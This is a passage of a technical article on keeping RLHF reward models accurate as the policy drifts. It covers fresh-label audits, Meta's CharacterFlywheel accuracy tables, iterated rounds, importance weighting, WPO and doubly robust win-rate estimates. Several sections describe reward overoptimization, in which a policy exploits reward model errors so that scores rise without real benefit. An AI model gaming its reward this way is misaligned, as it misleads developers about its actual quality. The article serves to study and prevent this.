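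The reward model's scores can help show whether agreement is low because the model is wrong about the new responses or because the new pairs are close. If the two scores in every fresh pair differ by one point, the model predicts that people will agree with it 73% of the time. If they agree only 57% of the time, it is wrong about these responses. If the differences have shrunk to 0.3 points, the model predicts about 57% agreement, so the same result means that the pairs are close. This comparison works only if the model's predicted agreement rates matched the actual rates on held-out pairs from the old batch.

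A fixed public benchmark is a poor substitute for new preference pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes reward models that did not match the policy or its training prompts. They scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind in reinforcement learning.

Disagreement between reward models is another warning sign, and detecting it requires no new labels. The Anthropic researchers split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores early in its training, but later the one not used to train the policy gave it lower scores than the other did.

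Agreement is much weaker evidence that all is well. In the answer-length example, each half of the data would contain only answers of up to 300 words, so both reward models would overrate 800-word answers equally. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal such shared errors. In a simple version of their model, every reward model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent private part. With three reward models,

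variance of the average score's error = shared variance + private variance / 3

expected disagreement = 2/3 × private variance.

If the error that the reward models share has a variance of 1 and each model's private error has a variance of 0.1, their average has an error variance of 1.03 and their disagreement is 0.07. With no shared error and a private variance of 1, these figures are 0.33 and 0.67. The second group disagrees ten times as much, but its average has about a third of the error variance. Disagreement is still a reason to ask for labels, but a developer also needs labels on pairs where the reward models agree, because they may share an error.

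### Reward models and prompts at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of these problems in a working product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta trained 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators made static comparisons of answers, in which they read an existing conversation and judged the last reply, and interactive ones, in which they chatted with the character themselves.

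The team retrained the reward model whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived, using all data up to that point. The table gives its accuracy in percent, first on static and then on interactive comparisons:

| Newest batch in training | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
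| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on static pairs that were only 25 days newer, and it was no better than chance on interactive ones. Harder pairs can't be the main reason, because a reward model trained on the later batches reached the usual 72% to 74% accuracy on them.

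It is less clear that the policy's movement caused the drop in accuracy. If the responses had drifted steadily away from the September data, accuracy should have kept falling, but it dropped at once and then stayed level. Each batch may have had its own peculiarities, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches captured relatively distinct preference patterns. Between batches, users' prompts changed, the product gained image generation, and some of the questions put to annotators changed. The table shows that old judgments did not carry over to new batches, but not how much each possible cause contributed to the loss.

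Version 12 is an example of reward rising without a matching benefit. For every new version, the team calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic from testers and annotators.

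In a one-week randomised test with real users, engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which users were active, hardly changed (+0.05%). Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions improved engagement again. This is encouraging, but the team based the limit on a single failure, and it also changed its data and annotation guidelines to curb a surge in emojis. The gap between the two win rates may have been the better warning, since one of them already suggested the model was worse. The limit also applies only to the change from one version to the next. If the Bradley-Terry model held across versions, five successive win rates of 60% would give the last version an 88% win rate over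 the starting point.

In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a randomised test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The comparison is fair because both copies started from the same point and were tested with users at the same time. But it did not test whether newer judgments help. Each prompt also included the conversation so far, with the older model's replies in it, so the advantage could come from newer topics, different users or more familiar replies.

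Depth also has a selection problem, because it leaves out inactive users. If casual users gave up on a character, the average among those who remained would rise even if nobody chatted more. Breadth increased too, so that explanation is unlikely here. But neither depth nor breadth measures whether users benefited. A person may chat longer because the character is good company, because it flatters them, or because it takes several messages to answer a question. The same team also found thumbs-up reactions too biased to train on directly.

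### How much new rounds help

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated labelling. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each step, the final gold score increases by

b × d × log k.

A second round adds 0.69 × b × d, a third adds 0.41 × b × d, and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very short steps. Under the formula, more rounds also don't reduce the error from ordinary noise in the reward model.

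In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL distance passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, but most of the gain had come by the third round and some overoptimization remained. Each round used pairs for only 1,000 prompts, so the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons does not hold in every setting.

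The safest starting point for each round was the original policy, before any reinforcement learning. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest batch or a mixed sample of the same size as that batch. By the fourth round the full set was four times as large, so its size may explain the advantage. But the mixed sample also did slightly better than the newest batch, which suggests that old labels are at least not harmful. Meta's table supports this, because later batches did not reduce accuracy on earlier ones.

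Older preference pairs may be less suitable for training the policy directly. In each of the six training rounds described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This is probably because a reward model can learn something general from two outdated answers, while DPO on those answers changes the probabilities of text that the policy rarely generates.

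If people's tastes have changed, old labels can mislead even for responses that the policy still generates. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that lowers the weight of old comparisons exponentially with age, and reports that standard DPO degrades without it. If the weight halves every three months, a comparison from six months ago counts a quarter as much as a new one.

### A schedule for the gardening chatbot

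Suppose the gardening company from the earlier audit is training version 4 with its 4,000 choices between answers from versions 2 and 3. It could proceed like this:

1. For each candidate version, draw 1,000 prompts at random from the latest month's questions. On 600 of them, people compare two answers from the candidate, which tests the reward model on the responses it will have to score next. On the other 400, they compare the candidate with version 3, which gives a human win rate to set against the reward model's.
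2. Mix in 200 held-out pairs from the old batch and have the same people judge them again. If the reward model still does well on these but badly on the new pairs, the new prompts or responses are the problem. If it does badly on both, people or instructions have probably changed. To separate prompts from responses, add some answers from version 3 to the new prompts.
3. Stop training and begin a new round if accuracy on the new pairs is more than five points below the reward model's stated confidence, or if its win rate exceeds the human one by more than ten. Scores beyond the range of the training pairs, a win rate above 65% or growing disagreement between reward models are reasons to run the first two steps early.
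4. In a new round, collect a few thousand pairs from several recent snapshots of the policy. Choose half of the prompts at random and half where the reward model's scores for different answers vary most, and record each prompt's chance of selection.
5. Retrain the reward model on all batches, keeping a held-out part of each for testing, and restart the policy from the version before reinforcement learning.

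The thresholds are rough choices, but the sample sizes follow from simple statistics. The margin of error is about 3.7 points either way for 70% accuracy on 600 pairs, and about 5 points for a 50% win rate on 400 pairs. A drop like the one at Meta would be obvious, but a five-point drop would need a second sample before anyone acted on it.

Several people should judge each test pair. In another experiment by Nie and colleagues, training a reward model hardly changed its accuracy on pairs labeled by one annotator, which went from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The company should still keep the pairs people disagree on, since dropping them would make the test easier than real use.

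The random half of each new batch matters because targeted selection can go wrong. When Nie and colleagues picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations, because the reward model scored long conversations lower regardless of quality. They then switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier experiment in which choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models did no better than choosing them at random. Using several snapshots of the model, as the Anthropic researchers did, offsets the loss of variety that reinforcement learning tends to cause.

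How often to check the judgments and collect new ones depends more on how quickly the policy changes than on how much time has passed. For Llama 2, Meta received labels weekly and collected new ones using the latest model before each round of tuning. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that its methods for choosing comparisons gave better and more stable results with small, frequent batches than with large ones. A company that leaves its model unchanged for months needs only an occasional check for changes in its users and their questions.

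Developers can collect new comparisons less often if they reweight old ones, or if they update the reward model on the policy's current responses without human labels, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). Neither method provides human judgments of unseen responses.

Vendors may not be able to collect new judgments on a schedule set by changes in the model. Lambert notes that vendors assign their workers weeks or months ahead, and that data often goes stale when a developer isn't ready to use it. The gardening company could book a fixed number of judgments per week and wait until the day to choose which snapshot of the model generates the answers.

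## Reweighting old comparisons to fit the current model

New judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer may first try reweighting the old ones. Suppose an earlier policy wrote all the answers that people compared, and the policy now in training writes longer answers. If the developer retrains the reward model with more weight on the old pairs that contain long answers, the model should become more accurate on the current policy's answers. Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives the weights for preference pairs and tests them on language models.

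### The weight of a pair

Let μ be the sampling policy and π the current one. The probability that a dataset entry consists of prompt x and responses A and B, with A preferred, is

P(x) × μ(A | x) × μ(B | x) × P(A preferred to B).

If the developer collected new pairs from the current policy, π would replace μ and the other factors would stay the same. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore leaves

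weight = [π(A | x) / μ(A | x)] × [π(B | x) / μ(B | x)].

If the current policy writes A three times as often as the old one did and B half as often, the pair counts 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times. The reward model then minimizes

weighted loss = average over old pairs of weight × [−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))].

Averaged over many possible datasets, the reweighted loss equals the loss on new pairs from the current policy with new human labels. This is inverse propensity weighting with π in the numerator, because the target is what the current policy writes. The calculation assumes that users still send the same mix of prompts and that people would judge the same pair as they did before. It corrects only for which responses were compared, not for who took part or who voted.

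### When weighting changes the result

Weights matter if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, because the frequency of each kind of pair then determines where the model is wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for DPO with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, a, and can only express scores close to a, −a and 0.

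Suppose the sampling policy writes A and C equally often and B a hundredth as often. About 98% of the pairs with two different responses then compare A with C. If the current policy writes all three equally often, each pair of A and C gets a weight of 0.45 and each pair that includes B gets 45. With unlimited data, the fitted scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1 | 2 | 0 |
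| Unweighted fit | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Weighted fit | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

The unweighted fit predicts that 86% of people prefer A to B, when only 27% do. More data from the same policy would not help, because the estimate does not approach the best available reward model for the current policy as the dataset grows. Ackermann and colleagues call such an estimate inconsistent. The weighted fit does approach that model. In the example, it correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks C above A. Weighting moves the errors to pairs that the current policy writes less often or where they reduce overall accuracy less. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose adding variables to the DPO loss so that it can express more sets of scores.

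If the model could give each response its own score, the weighted and unweighted fits would both recover the true scores, up to a constant. For any single pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the true one. A correctly specified model can achieve this for all pairs at once, so the weight on each pair doesn't matter. This result requires overlap, meaning that the data must contain the comparisons that determine the scores. Under these conditions, weighting is unnecessary for consistency and, with limited data, usually just adds noise.

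Real reward models are probably always misspecified to some degree. A larger network can represent more complicated preferences, but a model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model therefore depends on which policy wrote its training responses. Ideally, a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly would hardly depend on that policy, but with limited data it still does.

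### A few pairs can outweigh the rest

The response probabilities in the weight are products over tokens, so small per-token differences compound. Suppose the current policy gives each token of a 200-token response a slightly higher probability than the old policy did, with an average log-ratio of 0.02. The ratio for the whole response is then exp(200 × 0.02) = exp(4) ≈ 55. If the other response in the pair has the same ratio, the two ratios multiply to exp(8) ≈ 2,981.

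If one such pair appears among 999 pairs with a weight of 1, it makes up 75% of the total weight. The effective sample size is

(999 + 2,981)² / (999 + 2,981²) ≈ 1.8.

The reward model would learn mostly from one person's judgment of one pair, out of 1,000.

The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues also depends on the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ W × [4R + C × √(2 × ln(2/δ) / N)],

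where N is the number of pairs, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible unweighted loss on a pair. R measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. The excess loss is the gap between the fitted reward model and the best available one, both measured on the current policy's pairs. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, like the second term, so a largest weight of 10 requires 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. But even an excess loss of zero would not make the best available reward model a good one.

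A theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, gives a more direct estimate of how much data weighting needs. To estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, one needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the source. A pair contains two independently sampled responses, which doubles the divergence, so a developer needs about

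exp(2 × KL(π, μ)) pairs.

By this rule, a KL of 4 per response requires about 3,000 pairs, and a KL of 10 requires 485 million. The gardening company's 4,000 choices would be enough up to a KL of about 4. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, policies reached distances of about 200. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem is more precise than this rule, because the required number also depends on how widely the logarithms of the weights vary.

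A high effective sample size does not prove that there is enough data. Without the unusual pair, the remaining 999 pairs would have an effective sample size of 999, the highest possible, even though the pair that matters most would be missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly warn against judging accuracy by the variance observed in the sample. Another check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 because its expected value under the sampling policy is 1. An average far below 1 suggests that the data lack responses that the current policy tends to produce.

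*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions two ways to meet the requirement, which are to collect more samples or to bring the two distributions closer together by tempering. Flattening does the latter by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Other methods cap the weights or average them over tokens. They have these effects on the example with 1,000 pairs:

| Treatment | Weight of the unusual pair | Its share of the total | Effective sample size |
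|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,981 | 75% | 1.8 |
| Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 926 |
| Flattening, power 0.25 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 961 |
| Ratio per token, averaged over each response | 1.04 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Flattening, power 0.001 | 1.008 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Flattening the weights introduces bias. If the original weights were right, the unusual pair should count 2,981 times as much as the others, but after raising the weights to the power of 0.25, it counts 7.4 times as much.

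If the sampling policy is also the reference policy, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Flattening this ratio by raising it to the power 0.25 gives exp(r/(4β)), which is the ratio for a policy trained with a KL penalty four times as strong. The flattened weights therefore fit the reward model to a policy that has moved less far from the reference, apart from changing how much each prompt counts.

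Averaging over tokens is common in reinforcement learning, where developers also use importance weights to correct for responses generated a few policy updates earlier. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) averages because changes in a few tokens can otherwise make a response's ratio fluctuate sharply. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that the results are no longer correct importance weights, and *VESPO* (2026) explains that averaging removes the effect of response length. With a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, responses of 20 and 200 tokens should have ratios of 1.5 and 55, but averaging gives both a ratio of 1.02. *VESPO* instead multiplies a power of the full ratio by a factor that falls exponentially as the ratio grows, so responses with extremely large ratios hardly count.

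### Retraining the reward model in rounds

In principle, the weights change with every policy update. Retraining the reward model each time would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in rounds:

1. Sample pairs from the policy as it stands after imitation training, collect labels and train a reward model without weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for k updates, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization).
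3. Compute the weight of every old pair under the new policy, flatten the weights and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's internal estimates and return to step 2.

In the language experiments, each round of policy training used 100,000 generated responses. Computing the weights took about ten minutes and retraining the reward model took 42 minutes, compared with 169 minutes for a round of PPO. Shorter rounds gave worse results, perhaps because PPO needs time to rebuild its estimates after each reset.

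The main tests used a gold reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers and evaluate the trained policies. It labelled 278,496 pairs for TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts. A second task used short instructions from the chatbot dataset AlpacaFarm. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model rated above the dataset's reference answers. The method in the "Automatic labels" column adds pairs from the current policy and assumes that the better answer is the one whose meaning most of the policy's answers share.

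| Task and model | Before | DPO | PPO | Automatic labels | Reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | – | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | – | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
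| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

For Pythia 6.9B, Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. Reweighting scored highest in every row, but by only one or two points on AlpacaFarm. They repeated only the first row with different random seeds. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, PPO scored 57.0% on summarisation and reweighting scored 70.4%.

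It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the result from 59.6% to 67.5%. Retraining the reward model with weights added the other 4.2 points, but no experiment retrained it without weights. Retraining may help even without weights, because the new reward model makes different random mistakes, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

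The flattening makes this explanation more plausible. All the main language experiments raised the weights to a power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 2,981 into 1.008. Even a pair that the current policy is exp(100) times less likely to write would keep a weight of 0.90. The paper describes this setting as roughly equivalent to averaging over tokens on AlpacaFarm, but responses there have 106 tokens, so averaging would require a power of about 0.009. Stronger weights did not clearly help. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO in the same test.

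A small artificial task, in which a policy chooses points on a plane, gives better evidence for the weights themselves. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without flattening in this task. Their reward model was badly misspecified because its four hidden units could not represent the bumpy true reward. Ordinary PPO stagnated, while reweighting came close to the best possible policy within three rounds. But reliable weights require far less data for a policy over points on a plane than for one over texts of 100 tokens.

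### Weighting pairs in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but developers can weight its loss in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) multiplies each pair's loss by the same product of two ratios, with the reference policy in the denominator, and caps the result. In a summarisation test with Llama-3.2-3B, a cap of about 2.7 worked best. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained this way to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO.

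The weights seem to help mainly by slowing training. As training went on, the policy became less likely to produce the responses in the dataset, so their weights shrank and the loss had less effect. With a weak KL penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the policy trained with weights stopped changing at a KL of about 30. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of early stopping. At that KL, accurate weighting would need about exp(60), or 10²⁶, pairs, so the loss with capped weights can hardly be a good estimate of the loss on new pairs.

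Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, does not need the sampling policy's probabilities. It weights each labelled pair by π(A | x) × π(B | x), the product of the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. This product is proportional to how often the pair would appear if the current policy kept generating pairs and the developer kept only those already labelled in the dataset. In practice, WPO averages each response's log-probability over its tokens when computing the weight.

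Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, because an open question spreads probability over many good continuations. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the sum is 0.1 and each token's adjusted value is 1. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the adjusted values are about 1.10 and 0.12.

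Ackermann and colleagues object that the weights are correct only if the sampling policy was equally likely to generate every response. Suppose there are two kinds of answers, each with 100 equally likely wordings. The sampling policy generated the first kind 90% of the time, and the current policy generates each kind half the time. Every wording has a probability of 0.005 under the current policy, so WPO gives all pairs the same weight and the 9-to-1 imbalance remains. The correct ratios of current to sampling probability would be 0.56 for the first kind and 5 for the second. The thought experiment behind WPO overlooks that the dataset contains more answers of the kind the old policy preferred. Ackermann and colleagues accept WPO as a reasonable choice when the sampling policy is unknown.

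WPO has nevertheless produced gains. Zhou and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback's existing responses and averaged their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 over five runs. Mistral-7B scored 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. Without the adjustment for the prompt, WPO's score on Mistral was 22.0%. Ackermann and colleagues also left out this adjustment in their tests, and WPO beat DPO in three of six comparisons.

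These gains may not come from imitating on-policy data, since a correction for the sampling policy should need the weights for both responses. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone was usually worse than DPO. A simpler explanation is that the weighting reduces wasted updates, which lower the probability of responses the model would hardly ever write. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar method in reinforcement learning, where training skips responses that scored below average and that the current policy has become much less likely to write.

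Adding new responses improved scores more than reweighting the old pairs did. When Zhou and colleagues added responses from the model itself and from GPT-4 Turbo, plain DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama, well above WPO's scores on the old pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the new pairs, so better labels may account for part of the difference. Weighting the new pairs raised the scores further, to 42.0% and 45.8%.

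### Does a softmax guarantee overlap?

Importance weighting requires that the sampling policy could have generated any response the current policy can generate. Ackermann and colleagues state that language models always meet this condition because the softmax, which turns a network's outputs into token probabilities, never returns exactly zero. This holds when responses are sampled from the full softmax distribution, but some sampling methods set the probability of certain tokens to zero.

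Many systems exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) explains that top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, a token with a softmax probability of 0.96 is the only one the system can choose, even though the other tokens have a total softmax probability of 0.04. The recorded softmax probabilities are also wrong for the tokens that remain. If every token in a 200-token response had a softmax probability of 0.96, the system would be certain to produce that response, but the product of the recorded probabilities would be 0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003.

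*DeepSeek-V3.2* confirms that this mismatch makes training unstable. To fix this, DeepSeek saves the list of excluded tokens at each step and also excludes those tokens from the current policy when calculating the ratio. The weights are then valid for a restricted version of the current policy, but they give no information about responses that contain excluded tokens.

Temperature has a similar effect. At zero, the system always picks the most likely token, so only one response to each prompt is possible. At 0.7, a token with a softmax probability of 0.1, competing with one at 0.9, appears only about 4% of the time. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their labelled pairs at a temperature of 1, but used 0.7 for the responses in PPO and 0.01 for the final test. Weights calculated from unadjusted softmax probabilities would therefore fit neither the training nor the test responses exactly. Software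 can also introduce errors, because programs built to generate text quickly can assign slightly different probabilities from the programs used in training. If the log probabilities differed consistently by 0.005 per token, the ratio for a 200-token response would change by a factor of 2.7.

Often the developer doesn't know the sampling policy at all. A public dataset may contain answers from many models, including closed ones that nobody outside the company can query for probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. If all the models are available, the developer can use the mixture. In the gardening chatbot's data, version 3 wrote both answers in 80% of pairs and version 2 wrote both in the rest, so the denominator is

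0.8 × P₃(A) × P₃(B) + 0.2 × P₂(A) × P₂(B),

where P₃ and P₂ are the two versions' probabilities. This is no longer a product of one factor per response, because both answers in a pair come from the same version.

Even with perfect records, reweighting cannot supply judgments that the dataset lacks. In the earlier example with answer lengths, the dataset has no judgments of 800-word answers, even though such an answer has a positive softmax probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the related point that DPO's loss contains no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that is absent from the comparisons.

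### Easier propensities, harder variance

A developer who runs the sampling policy can calculate the probability of each response, whereas developers of recommender systems usually have to estimate propensities. The probability that people take part and vote is still as hard to estimate as it is in recommendation.

Variance is a much bigger problem for text than for films. In the film example, the smallest propensity was 0.05 and the largest weight 20. Weights for text are far more extreme because each response results from hundreds of token choices, and a preference pair contains two responses. A recommender can also keep its weights moderate by showing some items at random, but random text would be useless. Clipping transfers well to text because it has much the same effect as overestimating the smallest propensities, as Schnabel and colleagues advise. But when weights are this extreme,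 clipping or flattening them may leave little of the correction.

Importance weighting is therefore most promising when the policy has changed only slightly or its responses are short. The gardening company might use it to reweight comparisons from one snapshot of version 4 to fit a nearby one. The company should compare the result with a reward model retrained on the same pairs without weights, which takes little work and would show whether the weights made any difference.

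## Doubly robust estimates from preference pairs

The doubly robust estimate from the film example can tolerate errors in either the weights or the predictions. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies this idea to language models, using data in which every text has a numerical outcome. A preference pair shows only which of two texts was preferred. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives an estimate for pairs and uses it to build a training method called Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO).

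### A win rate against the sampling policy

The quantity they estimate is a win rate. Let π be the target policy and μ the sampling policy that wrote the compared responses. Then

value(π) = the chance that people prefer a response from π to a response from μ,

averaged over prompts. The value is 0.5 if the two policies are the same. This definition doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, so it also makes sense when people's preferences run in a cycle.

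A win rate ignores how much better the winner is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy whose answers all score 1 wins 73% of comparisons with answers that score 0. A policy whose answers score 4 half the time and −1 the other half has a higher average score, 1.5, but wins only 63%. If the developer can train a policy that always gives the best answer, that policy maximises both the win rate and the average score. With a more limited policy, the developer may have to trade one off against the other.

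In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The sampling policy produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the target policy reverses these probabilities. People prefer B to A 70% of the time, and choose at random between two copies of the same response.

| Target policy writes | Sampling policy writes | Chance of this pair | Target's response wins | Product |
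|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| A | B | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| B | A | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.448 |
| B | B | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.080 |

The products add up to 0.62, the true value. But the developer has no comparisons between the two policies, because the sampling policy wrote both responses in every pair. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 640 contain A twice, 40 contain B twice and 320 contain one of each. B wins 224 of these mixed pairs.

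### Building the estimate

The direct estimate uses a preference model g, where g(x, y, y′) is the predicted chance that people prefer response y to response y′. The target policy writes new responses to each prompt in the dataset, and g compares them with the responses already there:

direct estimate = average over pairs of ½ × [G(Y₁) + G(Y₂)].

Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses in a pair, and G(Y) is the average of g(x, y, Y) over new responses y from the target policy. The model g can be a Bradley-Terry reward model, a network that takes both responses as input together, or an AI judge. The direct estimate is 0.62 if g is right, but 0.50 if g always outputs 0.5, however many votes the developer has collected.

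The importance-sampling estimate uses the votes and no preference model. Let Z be 1 if the person chose Y₁ and 0 if they chose Y₂, and let w(Y) = π(Y | x) / μ(Y | x). Then

importance-sampling estimate = average over pairs of ½ × [w(Y₁) × Z + w(Y₂) × (1 − Z)].

The estimate is half the average weight of the winning response. In the example, A has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and B has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A wins 640 + 96 = 736 of the 1,000 pairs and B wins 264, so the estimate is (736 × 0.25 + 264 × 4) / 2,000 = 0.62. Only one response at a time needs a weight, because the opponent is supposed to come from the sampling policy. The estimate therefore needs about exp(KL) pairs instead of exp(2 × KL), by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of thumb.

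The formula uses each pair twice. Both responses come from the sampling policy, so either one can stand in for the target's response, with the other as its opponent. Using only w(Y₁) × Z would also give 0.62 on average, but the variance per pair would be 1.75 instead of 0.68, so the developer would need about 2.6 times as many pairs for the same precision.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and corrects it with the preference model's errors on the recorded votes:

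doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + average over pairs of ½ × [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] × [Z − g(x, Y₁, Y₂)].

Suppose g predicts 0.5 for every pair. Pairs of identical responses contribute nothing to the correction, because their weights cancel. In the mixed pairs, B's win rate is 0.2 higher than g predicts, and B's weight is 3.75 higher than A's. These pairs make up 32% of the data, so the correction is 0.32 × ½ × 3.75 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the estimate is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62.

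Now suppose that g is right but the developer wrongly believes that the sampling policy wrote A and B equally often. The weights are then 0.4 and 1.6. This does no harm, because the errors of a correct preference model average zero in every kind of pair, whatever their weights. The table gives the expected result of each method:

| Preference model | Assumed sampling probabilities of A and B | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
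|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 and 0.2 (right) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 (right) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Right | 0.5 and 0.5 (wrong) | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

In the last row, the difference between the weights is 1.2 instead of 3.75, so the correction is only about 0.04. The remaining error is 0.32 × ½ × (3.75 − 1.2) × (0.7 − 0.5) ≈ 0.08, which is proportional to the product of the error in the weights and the error in the preference model.

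When both parts are wrong, the correction can also make the estimate worse. If the developer believes the sampling policy wrote B only 5% of the time, B's weight is 16 and the estimate is slightly above 1, which is impossible for a win rate.

### What the theorems assume and guarantee

Xu and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same sampling policy. They also assume coverage, meaning that the weights never exceed some fixed number W, whether they are calculated from the true or the estimated sampling probabilities. Finally, the preference model and the estimated sampling policy must come from different data than the votes used in the correction, which a developer can arrange by splitting the dataset.

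Let e₁ be the preference model's typical error on pairs from the sampling policy, and e₂ the typical relative error of the estimated sampling probabilities. With n pairs, the mean squared error of the estimate is

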